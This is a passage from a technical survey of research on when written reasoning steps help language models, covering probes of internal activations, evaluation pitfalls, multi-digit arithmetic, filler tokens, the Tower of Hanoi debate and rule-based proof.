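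Steps also made all six image-reading models worse at recognizing a face among people who fit the same description. When models had to learn labels that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions, steps slowed their learning, in one case by 331%. Steps did not consistently hurt models on three other kinds of task that people do worse at when they think aloud. Liu and colleagues suggest that steps hurt when language is badly suited to the pattern. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) reports that direct answering was also consistently better, across 16 models and nine datasets, when the model had to infer a pattern from pairs of inputs and outputs.

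Written rules may share this weakness, since they also have to put the pattern into words. For such tasks, examples in the prompt could work better than rules extracted from them. The formula for the share recovered isn't useful here because the benefit of steps is negative.

Thinking hurts newer models less consistently. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking on character-level tasks, such as recognizing palindromes, when the prompt contained one worked example. Thinking made practically no difference to Gemma4-31B on the tasks it had nearly mastered. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker means but hurt on some trick questions where the model's first answer was right. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found little significant harm from thinking in Qwen3 models.

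The rules extracted by Prompt-Level Distillation helped least on LogiQA, possibly because its logic questions need intermediate steps. However, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that ordinary models outperformed thinking models on the related benchmark LogiQA2, which suggests that the questions mainly test pattern recognition. The comparison is inconclusive because it used different models, and the ordinary ones may have written steps in their responses. Running the four conditions on LogiQA with a single model would be more informative than either result.

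### Whether the answer exists before the steps

Researchers can also check whether a model's internal activations encode the answer before the model writes anything. They train a probe, a small classifier that predicts one value from the activations at a given position and layer. If a probe can predict the final answer at that point, the written steps may contribute little to the answer.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tried this on problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", where the model first works out that B is 5 and then that A is 6. In nine models, the best probe found the value of A in 18% to 26% of cases before the steps began, and in 93% to 100% while the model was writing them. B takes only one addition, and probes found it beforehand in 29% to 67% of cases. Kudo and colleagues also replaced some of the model's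 activations with those from a different problem. This could change the final answer when done at the written steps, but not at the problem statement, so the models were using the steps.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probed two models on 12 tasks. One task, parity, was to decide whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times. In a model trained on these tasks, the probe predicted the answer with 51% accuracy, no better than guessing, when only one digit remained to be counted, and with 97% accuracy after the last one. On questions about common sense and general knowledge, by contrast, a rough signal of the answer was often present from the start.

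These findings are weaker evidence about the need for steps than they seem. A model that will write out a calculation doesn't have to finish it in advance, so a missing early answer does not show that the model couldn't have answered directly. In Xu and colleagues' results, the early signal was less accurate on almost all tasks than the answers the same model gave with thinking off. For parity, those direct answers were also close to random, even though the task is in TC0. A developer can conclude from these poor direct answers that this model needs steps for parity, while the probe helps explain what the steps do.

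Early signals might still help decide whether to use thinking on a given question. Xu and colleagues turned thinking off whenever the signal reached high confidence within the first five tokens. Qwen3-32B then skipped thinking on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, 12.4% of the MMLU questions and none of the parity problems. Accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 points, but the savings were small because the model skipped thinking on an average of 2.8% of questions per task.

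### How the test can mislead

The most common fault is probably that the model writes out steps in the direct condition. The easiest way to detect this is by the length of the response, since a one-word label should take only a few tokens. Sprague and colleagues recorded where the answer appeared in each response to make sure it came early under the direct prompt. Kurtulush limited direct responses to 32 tokens on three of the benchmarks and 64 on MATH. These limits prevent a long solution, but even 32 tokens are enough for a short equation or two.

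A limit can also cause the opposite error, making steps look more necessary than they are, by cutting off the answer. A model that starts to explain itself may run out of tokens before it answers, and its response is then marked wrong even if the model could have solved the problem. Responses that end exactly at the limit are a sign of this. Kurtulush found that fewer than 1% of responses lacked a usable answer, but a program that looks for a number may accept an intermediate result from an unfinished calculation. A limit that is too low can also cut off answers in the condition with steps. Faisal and colleagues avoided this in their test of thinking budgets by limiting only the reasoning trace and leaving enough tokens for the response.

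Faults in the scoring program can create a false effect. Kurtulush reported in an early draft that steps seriously hurt performance on MMLU and ARC. The program had taken the first capital letter from A to D as the answer, so it recorded "A" whenever a response went through the options in order. A different fault left stray formatting markers in the HumanEval programs, which stopped correct code from running and lowered Qwen-2.5-32B's direct score from 62.2% to 15.9%. Reading twenty or thirty responses marked wrong in each condition is usually enough to find such faults.

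If a model has seen the test questions in training, it may remember the answers and appear not to need steps. To check, Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K test with new names and numbers in the same problems. Steps still raised scores by 60 to 65 points, so memory can't explain the gap. But the direct score of Qwen-2.5-32B fell from 39.9% to 30.4%, which suggests that it had remembered some answers. Kurtulush did not run this check on MMLU or ARC. In 2018, no system did significantly better than chance on ARC-Challenge, while Kurtulush's models answered 82% to 95% of its questions correctly without steps. They may simply be better models, but they may also have remembered answers, so the result is poor evidence that the questions need no reasoning. A developer's own unpublished cases are a much safer test.

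Shortcuts have a similar effect, because the model gets the answer without doing the task. Kurtulush cites a study of SNLI, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether a claim follows from a text. A classifier that saw only the claim was right 67% of the time. The same check would be easy to run on the confidentiality agreements. If a model can often guess the label from the claim alone, its direct score is weak evidence that it can read a contract in one pass. Answer options are another source of shortcuts. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that, on questions about what other people believe or intend, models often worked backwards from the options instead of reasoning from the story. Asking for the answer without showing options prevents this.

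Comparing one model with thinking on and off can also be unfair. *OptimalThinkingBench* found that Qwen3 models with thinking off did worse on questions with numerical answers than the older Qwen2.5 models, even though some of the older models were no larger. Training the Qwen3 models to think may have weakened their direct answers. If so, a test on such a model would overstate how much the task needs intermediate steps, and it helps to test a model without a thinking mode as well.

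Some providers hide a model's reasoning or don't let users turn it off. Liu and colleagues could not turn off reasoning in OpenAI's o1-preview, so they compared it with direct answers from GPT-4o. On the artificial grammars, o1-preview scored 57.7% and GPT-4o 94.0%. Some of this 36.3-point difference may be due to the models rather than the reasoning steps, so the 23.1 points that GPT-4o itself lost when reasoning step by step is the more trustworthy figure. Hidden reasoning usually shows up as more billed output tokens than the visible response contains, or as a long delay before a short answer. A model that always reasons can't be used for the direct-answer conditions, even if its visible answers are short.

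## Arithmetic and other procedures the prompt can state in full

Long multiplication is the simplest example of a procedure that a prompt can state in full. Practically every current model has already learned the method, so if a model gets a product wrong with the rule in its prompt, it almost certainly made a mistake in carrying out the steps rather than lacking the rule.

### One multiplication in full

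Take 4,837 × 692. Written out by the usual rule, the calculation is:

1. 4,837 × 600 = 2,902,200
2. 4,837 × 90 = 435,330
3. 4,837 × 2 = 9,674
4. 2,902,200 + 435,330 = 3,337,530
5. 3,337,530 + 9,674 = 3,347,204

The first three lines depend only on the question, so three people could do them at the same time. Line 4 depends on the results of lines 1 and 2, and line 5 depends on the results of lines 3 and 4. A model that writes out these lines can work through them one at a time.

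A direct answer starts with the first digit of 3,347,204, which is the hardest digit to produce first. The table groups the twelve single-digit products by column.

| Column | Products | Sum | Sum with carry | Digit written | Carry passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7×2 | 14 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 3×2 + 7×9 | 69 | 70 | 0 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 8×2 + 3×9 + 7×6 | 85 | 92 | 2 | 9 |
| Thousands | 4×2 + 8×9 + 3×6 | 98 | 107 | 7 | 10 |
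| Ten thousands | 4×9 + 8×6 | 84 | 94 | 4 | 9 |
| Hundred thousands | 4×6 | 24 | 33 | 33 | – |

A model could work out all twelve products at once, and then all six sums, but the carries make each column depend on the ones to its right. The leftmost column adds up to 24, and a carry of 9 from the next column raises it to 33, so the answer begins with a 3 instead of a 2. The model therefore has to work out the products, the sums and enough of the carries in the forward pass that produces its first token. The 4 depends only on 7 × 2, but the model writes it last. Each token of the answer brings another forward pass, but these tokens record none of the column sums or carries, so they are presumably much less useful than written steps.

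Since multiplication is in TC0, theory still allows a single pass to do all of this.

Each written step also has to be small enough for the model to do reliably. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained six-layer models to write out partial products. For 983 × 43, one model correctly wrote 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9, but gave the total as 43,992 instead of 42,269. It could add two numbers of up to three digits 93% of the time, but the format required it to add all six numbers in one step. Kasliwal suggests adding them in pairs with written subtotals, which seems sensible but has not been tested yet.

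### Accuracy with and without steps

*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) tested eight large models on 500 problems per operation. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the true result to 15 significant digits. The table gives GPT-5's results at its highest and lowest reasoning settings, with the average number of tokens per problem.

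| Task | Accuracy, maximal | Tokens | Accuracy, minimal | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest or smallest of a list | 100.0% | 585 | 98.8% | 20 |
| Addition and subtraction | 98.4% | 3,779 | 76.6% | 21 |
| Multiplication | 97.8% | 8,749 | 14.2% | 21 |
| Division | 91.4% | 16,165 | 6.6% | 22 |
| Standard deviation | 34.4% | 19,709 | 3.8% | 21 |

At the minimal setting, 21 tokens leave room for little more than the answer. GPT-5 hardly needs intermediate tokens to find the largest of up to five numbers, but it can do few of the multiplications without them.

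We can infer little about short numbers from GPT-5's 14.2%, because most of the problems were long. The two factors together had between 2 and 34 digits, spread roughly evenly over that range. A model that solved every problem with up to six digits in total and none of the longer ones would score about 15%. So GPT-5 may be able to multiply two three-digit numbers directly but fail on slightly longer ones.

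Other models gained less from reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 20.6% to 42.2% on multiplication, using about 11,900 tokens per problem at the higher setting, while GPT OSS 120B reached 87.2% with 1,820. Kreitner and colleagues told all the models not to use a calculator but could not check whether the closed ones complied, so they treat the closed models' figures as upper bounds.

Some newer models can multiply longer numbers directly. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked 13 models to multiply 1,000 pairs of four-digit numbers, with ten solved examples in the prompt and reasoning turned off. They also tested nested arithmetic, such as ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) × 2, where % gives the remainder after division. The test problems were longer than this example, with five to seven operations on numbers between −99 and 99. The table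 shows some of the models.

| Model | Four-digit multiplication | Nested arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 51.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 23.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.5% | 12.4% |

According to Baherwani and colleagues, most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications directly, but even the leading models cannot solve five-digit ones. The claim about five digits is a little surprising given the near-perfect scores at four digits, and it may not hold for long.

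Nearly all the models did worse on the nested problems than on multiplication, even though the nested problems use much smaller numbers and fewer operations. The 16 single-digit multiplications in a product of two four-digit numbers can all happen at once, but the outer operations in a nested expression need the results of the inner ones. Qwen3.5-397B is the clearest example, with almost perfect multiplication but fewer than one in five nested problems right. GPT-5.5 can do both, so at least one model can carry out a chain of a few operations in a forward pass.

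The figures for GPT-5.5 may be too high, however. Baherwani and colleagues discarded responses in which a model wrote out its reasoning despite the instructions. Models do this more often on hard problems, so the problems that were scored are easier than average. For most models, the researchers prevented written reasoning by starting the response with "Answer:", but the interfaces for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 don't allow this. The way a provider runs a model also affects its score. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% on multiplication through an online service and 90.6% on the researchers' own machines, where it scored zero without the ten examples.

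Small models reach their limit much earlier. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that Gemma-4-E2B could directly solve 40% of two-digit by two-digit multiplications, 2.6% of three-digit by three-digit ones, and 0.8% of four-digit by three-digit ones, such as 4,837 × 692. At most sizes, accuracy also fell as more columns passed on a carry.

Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were often close, with an average error of 1.1%. For 4,837 × 692, an error of that size would give about 3,310,000 or 3,384,000. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 93% of the time, compared with 44% by chance. The model seems to estimate the size of the answer and work out some properties of its digits without going through the schoolbook method. Bolton and colleagues did not find this pattern in the Llama and Gemma models, so it doesn't describe how models multiply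 in general. But the right length and first digits are poor evidence that the rest of an answer is correct.

### Filler tokens as a control

Written steps give a model extra tokens and intermediate results to read back. To separate these two effects, researchers test filler tokens, a fixed text that contains no information about the question. If filler helped as much as real steps, the content of the steps would not matter. Wei and colleagues' models did no better with a row of dots than without one, but some recent models do benefit from filler.

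Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler, including numbers in order, animal names and the word "pause" repeated many times. Counting from 1 to 100 after the question raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic. Across all 13 models, the effect on multiplication ranged from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 10. Baherwani and colleagues note that these gains are small compared with those from a real chain of thought on the same problems. So most of the benefit of written steps comes from what the steps contain, though the extra tokens alone improve accuracy for some models.

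One possible reason is that each filler token gives the model another position at which to process the question. It could, for example, work on different single-digit products at different positions and collect the results when it answers. This would add parallel work but no serial depth, consistent with the theory of padded transformers. Nested arithmetic can benefit too, because separate brackets don't depend on each other.

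This can't be the whole explanation. In one experiment, counting as filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when the filler positions could not attend to anything before them, including the question. The model could not have worked on the question at those positions, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributes its attention. Filler can also lower scores for reasons unrelated to computation. Animal names lowered Qwen3.5-397B's score from 90.6% to zero because the model stopped giving short answers. Anyone who uses filler as a control should therefore try more than one kind.

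Filler helped much more after the question than before it. Repeating "pause" after the question improved Opus 4.5's multiplication by 8.9 points, while repeating it before the question improved multiplication by only 1.6 points and worsened nested arithmetic by 1.6. At each token, the model can only use the text before it, so it can't use filler that precedes the question to process the question. A system prompt also comes before the question, so making it longer doesn't provide even the modest benefit of filler placed afterward.

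### Formulating a problem and calculating the answer

To solve a word problem, a model has to find the right calculation and then do it. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested these two steps separately on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used four versions of each problem. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The model had to give the answer, calculate 12 × (50/60) without the story, or write down that expression without calculating it. In the fourth version, Weng earned x dollars an hour and worked for y minutes, and the model had to write x × (y/60). The table shows how much a chain of thought added on average for four of the models.

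| Given | Required | Gain from chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Story with numbers | 10 | 62.8 points |
| 12 × (50/60) | 10 | 58.7 points |
| Story with numbers | 12 × (50/60) | 17.6 points |
| Story with letters | x × (y/60) | 6.7 points |

Nearly all of the benefit of a chain of thought was in the calculation. Without one, the models were also better at finding the expression than at calculating its value. For the two largest models, a chain of thought raised accuracy on the version with letters by only about one point, even though Qwen2.5-32B got only 76.8% of these expressions right.

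Formulation looks easier than calculation in this comparison partly because its answers are longer. An expression such as 12 × (50/60) is a series of tokens, and the model can read the earlier ones as it decides on the next. For a problem with six steps, writing the expression can amount to writing a plan one step at a time. When the answer is just the number 10, the model has no earlier steps to read back. The experiment therefore does not establish that a model can formulate a long problem in a single forward pass.

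The evidence is more direct for very short problems. Cheng and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on two problems with different numbers and operations, such as 5 + 3 and 11 − 7, and copied the model's internal state at one layer from the first run into the second. At layers 13 and 14, this made the model more likely to answer 18, which is 11 + 7, so the copied state contained the operation but not yet the numbers. By layer 18, copying the state produced 8, the answer to the first problem. The model apparently determines the operation first and calculates the answer a few layers later, within one pass. Copying a state from a problem with letters also worked, so the representation of "subtract" does not seem to depend on particular numbers.

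A developer can write rules for formulation, such as converting minutes to hours before multiplying by an hourly wage. On problems like these, such rules would help with a step the models already do fairly well. In Sprague and colleagues' experiment with plans, too, most of the gain came from working through the plan.

### Rules that made the model write its steps

Detailed rules in the prompt greatly improved arithmetic in older work. In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022), Zhou, Nova and colleagues gave Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, a prompt containing three additions worked out in great detail, with answers of up to five digits. Codex could then add numbers almost perfectly until the answers were 19 digits long, when it began to run out of space for its text. With written instructions but no worked examples, accuracy fell as the numbers got longer.

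The detail mattered because an ordinary worked example doesn't fully specify the rule for carrying. In 182 + 376, the ones column (2 + 6) carries nothing and the tens column (8 + 7) carries 1. Someone who had never seen addition might conclude that the tens column always carries. Zhou and colleagues therefore explained how each column's sum determines the carry. They also had the model copy the remaining digits at every step, so that it could always take the last one instead of counting to the correct position.

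Zhou and colleagues' prompts reduced errors by a factor of about nine for addition, five for multiplication and two for subtraction, compared with the best other prompts. But Codex wrote out every step instead of answering directly. Whenever the final sum was right, all the steps were right too. When the researchers put the same kind of mistake into every step of the examples, accuracy fell to almost zero. If the prompt had merely reminded Codex of a skill it already had, accuracy would probably not have fallen so far.

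For multiplication, they adjusted the size of the steps to the model. Multiplying every pair of digits separately would have taken too many steps, but Codex was good at multiplying a single digit by a number of up to three digits. The prompt let it do these multiplications in one step and split longer numbers into groups. For 4,837 × 6, the model calculates 4,000 × 6 and 837 × 6 and adds the results. Kasliwal's tiny models, by comparison, had to write steps of very uneven size, with trivial products followed by an addition that was too hard for them.

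Prompts can still improve the steps of recent models. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to multiply numbers as polynomials. In this form, 4,837 becomes 4x³ + 8x² + 3x + 7 and 692 becomes 6x² + 9x + 2. Their product is

24x⁵ + 84x⁴ + 98x³ + 85x² + 69x + 14,

and setting x to 10 gives 3,347,204. The coefficients are the column sums from the table above. The powers of x label each digit with its column, which makes it easier for the model to find the digits it needs. With this prompt, Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary one. Both models were in thinking mode, so the gain came from better steps.

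### Keeping a running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that tests only execution, since the model needs no plan and no outside knowledge beyond how to add. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of many five-letter words a number between −99 and 99, then a list of words whose numbers the model has to add up. If "apple" is 41, "chair" is −17 and "river" is 58, the total is 82.

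Each model's score was the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. When answering directly, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words, and none of the large models tested got past six. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of V3, managed more than 100. Among the other thinking models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

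The failure at four to six words reflects what these models learned rather than a limit on serial depth, and further training could change it. To add up a list, a model could look up all the numbers at once and sum them in parallel, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the task is parallelizable in theory.

In another test, models received one word per turn and wrote the new total each time. The previous total was always in the text, so each turn required only one lookup and one addition. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but it had made a mistake by turn 15 in over half of the runs. Writing down intermediate results makes each step possible, but a long procedure still fails if the model gets any step wrong.

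Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. It then completes t steps without error with probability pᵗ. To find the length H at which this probability has dropped to s, we solve

pᴴ = s, so H ln p = ln s, and therefore H = ln s ÷ ln p.

For a success rate s of one half, ln s is −0.693. With a per-step accuracy p of 0.99, ln p is −0.01005 and the feasible length H is about 69 steps. With p = 0.999, ln p is −0.0010005 and H is about 693 steps. Raising per-step accuracy by 0.9 percentage points therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long. GPT-5's 2,176 steps at a success rate of 80% correspond to an accuracy of about 99.99% per step.

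The assumptions don't hold exactly. In the experiments with one word per turn, accuracy fell as the runs went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues showed this by replacing the model's past answers with invented ones. When all 99 earlier answers were correct, models with over 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100, but they did worse the more errors the history contained. The Qwen3 models in thinking mode were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong.

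Raju and Netrapalli also found that a constant, independent error rate fits the data poorly. They tested three thinking models on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts. In their own account, small errors in attention add up over the text and cause a wrong token once they cross a threshold. The resulting formula has two parameters, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c simplifies to

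1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

Suppose accuracy is 50% at 100 steps. A constant error rate would give 71% at 50 steps and 25% at 200, while this formula gives 94% and 16%. A model can therefore look very reliable on medium-sized cases and fail on cases only a few times longer. The formula fitted almost all of the data well, but this is only indirect evidence about attention because other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

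The formula failed completely in one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. The erratic pattern disappeared when the prompt made the model follow one specific procedure digit by digit. Pro had probably been using different methods for different lengths. Stating a procedure in the prompt can therefore be useful even if the model has already learned it, because it makes the model's behaviour more predictable.

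### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known experiment on giving a model a whole procedure uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short procedure solves it. To move n disks, first move the n − 1 smaller ones to the middle peg in the same way, then move the largest disk to the third peg, then move the smaller ones on top of it, again in the same way. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

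*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested thinking models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on this and three other puzzles, with 25 attempts at each size. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain number of disks, and near that point the models began to write shorter reasoning traces. Putting the algorithm in the prompt did not improve the results. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising and took it as a sign of basic limits in the models' reasoning.

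The last result is less surprising if we separate stating a procedure from executing it. The puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models could almost certainly have stated the procedure without the prompt. Even with the procedure in the prompt, they still had to carry out every move.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), one of several replies to *The Illusion of Thinking*, objects that the test confuses reasoning with the ability to write out a very long list. The original study limited output to 64,000 tokens. For 15 disks, that allows fewer than two tokens per move, which is not enough to name a disk and two pegs. The reply instead asked several models for a Lua function that prints the 15-disk solution, and they succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens.

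The objection about output is clearly right for 15 disks. The program is good evidence that the models know the procedure, but it isn't evidence that they can carry it out, since a computer does that when it runs the program. This distinction may not matter for many practical purposes, because the user gets the right moves either way.

Ordinary execution errors might explain the failures on smaller puzzles. The output limit does not, because Shojaee and colleagues report that the models stopped well short of it on those puzzles. A solution for ten disks has 1,023 moves, and one illegal move makes it wrong. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would produce a perfect solution 36% of the time, and one that gets 99% right would almost never do so. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before they failed, which is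 hard to explain if they had no plan.

The experiment by Raju and Netrapalli is a better test of this explanation. They asked for only the first c moves of a puzzle with ten disks, which kept the output short, and labelled the disks in random order so that the models could not recite a memorized solution. The prompt included a rule for finding which disk moves from the position of the last 1 in the move's number, written in binary. Move 12 is 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. The model can apply this rule without knowing any earlier move. Accuracy still fell as c grew, along the same kind of curve as for reversing a list, which few people would call reasoning. This makes a gradual build-up of small errors more plausible than a sudden collapse of reasoning.

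Another way to reduce the output is to split the puzzle into stages, with each prompt starting from the position the previous stage reached. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Splitting the puzzle keeps each response short, but the model must still execute each stage accurately, because the next stage starts from any wrong position it reaches.

The number of moves is also a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty, as *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* argues. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move. In Blocks World, another of the four puzzles, the player rearranges stacks of blocks in as few moves as possible. Its solutions are much shorter, but the player has many possible moves at each point, and finding the shortest solution is NP-hard. A model may therefore get through a hundred moves of the Tower of Hanoi and still fail at a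 puzzle that takes far fewer but requires search.

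## Symbolic proof

A proof is a list of statements, each of which is an assumption or follows from earlier statements by an accepted rule of inference. A user may want a model to say whether a conclusion follows, to find a proof of it, or to write the proof out. Saying whether a conclusion follows takes one word, so a model could in principle answer without writing intermediate steps. Finding a proof means searching through possible lines of argument, most of which fail. If the user wants the proof written out, the steps are the answer, and no prompt can remove them. A prompt that contained a finished forty-line proof would save the model the search, but the model would still have to write forty lines.

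Those lines also serve as a chain of thought, so a model that starts on the proof without reasoning first may do much better than one that has to give the verdict in a single word.

A correct verdict is weak evidence that the model has found a proof. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) asked models whether a statement follows from a program in Prolog, a programming language based on facts and if-then rules. They made some statements unprovable by altering one fact needed for the proof. On the hardest problems, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of 100 unprovable statements, but it identified the altered fact in its reasoning summary in only 34 of those cases. A model can also find a proof and still give the wrong verdict. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote out its full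 reasoning on seven-step problems but answered "False" 31 times when the answer was "True".

### If-then rules and changing facts

Suppose a customs office has four rules:

1. A parcel from abroad that contains food needs an inspection.
2. A parcel that needs an inspection and arrives at the weekend goes into storage.
3. A parcel in storage that contains food needs refrigeration.
4. A parcel that contains medicine and arrives at the weekend needs refrigeration.

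Forward chaining applies the rules by adding a rule's conclusion to the known facts whenever all of its conditions hold, and repeating this until no new facts appear.

The prompt could contain the method and all four rules for deciding whether a parcel needs refrigeration, but the chain of derivations depends on the parcel. If the parcel contains food, comes from abroad and arrives on a Saturday, we derive inspection, then storage, then refrigeration, which takes three rounds. If it contains medicine and arrives on a Saturday, one round is enough. If it contains food and arrives on a Saturday from within the country, no rule applies and the answer is no.

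The exception is when the facts are fixed as well as the rules, for example because every question is about the same parcel. The developer can then run the method once and list every conclusion that follows from them. The list can't have more entries than the rules have different conclusions, so it easily fits in a prompt, and the model only has to look up the answer.

If the rules are fixed and the facts vary, the developer can still do part of the reasoning in advance by rewriting the rules to mention only facts about the parcel itself. The rewritten rule is that a parcel needs refrigeration if it arrives at the weekend and contains either medicine or food from abroad. This small case of knowledge compilation replaces three rounds with one check. It works less well when rules have many conditions. If a conclusion has ten conditions and each can be met in two ways, there are 1,024 combinations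 to list. A nested version would be much shorter, but the model would again have to settle the inner conditions first. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, likewise point out that combining rules with several conditions can produce exponentially many new rules.

### Checking, deriving and deciding

Checking a finished proof is comparatively easy. Each line only has to follow from the earlier lines it cites, so a checker can examine all the lines at once, and a longer proof needs little extra depth. Models seem to benefit from this. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), accuracy at checking proofs held steady or declined gently as the proofs got longer. When models had to fill in missing parts of a proof instead, most of the ten best did worse with even modest increases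 in length, though the drop was very gentle for the top four.

Deriving facts from if-then rules is harder to do in one pass because the problem is P-complete. But the total work is small, since an ordinary program can derive them in time proportional to the length of the rules and facts.

Deciding whether a formula of propositional logic is valid is much harder still. Such a formula combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and is valid if it is true whatever values the variables have. With 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ combinations of values, and every known method takes exponential time on some formulas. Even when a formula is known to be valid, a proof may be too long to write down.

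The standard example is the pigeonhole principle. If n + 1 pigeons sit in n holes, at least two share a hole. To express this in propositional logic, we write one condition for each pigeon (it is in at least one hole) and one for each hole and pair of pigeons (they are not both in that hole). For 11 pigeons and 10 holes, that makes 11 + 10 × 55 = 561 conditions. Proving the principle means showing that these conditions can't all be true.

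Resolution is a proof system with a single rule, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". With two pigeons and one hole, the conditions are p₁, p₂ and "not p₁ or not p₂", where p₁ means that pigeon 1 is in the hole. Combining p₁ with "not p₁ or not p₂" gives "not p₂", which contradicts p₂, so the proof takes two steps. But in 1985 Armin Haken proved that the length of the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the number of holes, while the number of conditions grows only as the cube of that number.

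Haken's theorem doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, unlike most of the limits on a single forward pass. It also applies to people, conventional software and models with unlimited thinking time, because no short resolution proof exists. But the limit is specific to resolution. Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that the pigeonhole principle has proofs of polynomial length in the usual textbook calculus, where a line can be any formula and a proof can therefore count the pigeons. A prompt that suggests counting, or a proof system that allows it, can therefore make the answer far shorter. A model that recognizes the principle can also say that it holds without writing any proof.

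### Direct answers at different depths

Vompa and Tammet ran a nearly ideal test of whether explaining a procedure to a model can replace having the model carry it out step by step. They gave open models with about 30 billion parameters a list of facts and if-then rules and asked whether a statement was provable. Every prompt explained forward chaining, then asked for either the answer alone or the steps followed by the answer. The depth of a provable statement was the number of rounds of forward chaining needed to derive it, up to six. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

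The problems came from two generators developed for an earlier benchmark, SimpleLogic. One arranges statements in levels, with rules leading from each level to the next, and adds distracting rules. On these problems, direct answers were no better than guesses at depths of two or more. The other generator picks facts and rules at random, and direct accuracy on its problems fell below 70% at depths greater than two. With written steps, Qwen 3 30B stayed above 90% on both kinds of problem. The prompt for written steps also included a short example of a step, but this can hardly explain such a large gap.

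Even the direct scores on the random problems may overstate how well the model reasons. In those problems, a statement is more likely to be provable if it is the conclusion of many rules (the correlation is 0.49, against 0.09 for the problems with levels). A model could therefore count rules to guess whether a statement is provable, without deriving anything.

Some tests make guessing far easier. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, report nearly perfect scores for most of 16 open models on chains of up to 128 rules, including models that give only a short answer. But the correct answer to all of these questions was "True". In another part of the benchmark, they added a contradiction and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct, although the prompt didn't tell the models to give this answer when premises conflict. The short-answer models scored essentially zero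 on that part. A program that always printed "True" would get the same results, so the benchmark is a poor measure of how long a chain a model can follow directly.

Training can extend what a model does in one pass. Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers to answer directly, and the table shows the models' accuracy on random problems with a depth of five.

| Layers | One condition per rule | Three conditions per rule |
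|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 60% |
| 4 | 92% | 65% |
| 8 | 98% | 90% |

Theory predicts this difference, because neighbouring rules with one condition can be merged and rules with several conditions generally can't. Probes of the eight-layer model are consistent with this prediction. With one condition per rule, the answer became readable after a number of layers close to the logarithm of the depth, while with three conditions it became readable after about as many layers as there were rounds.

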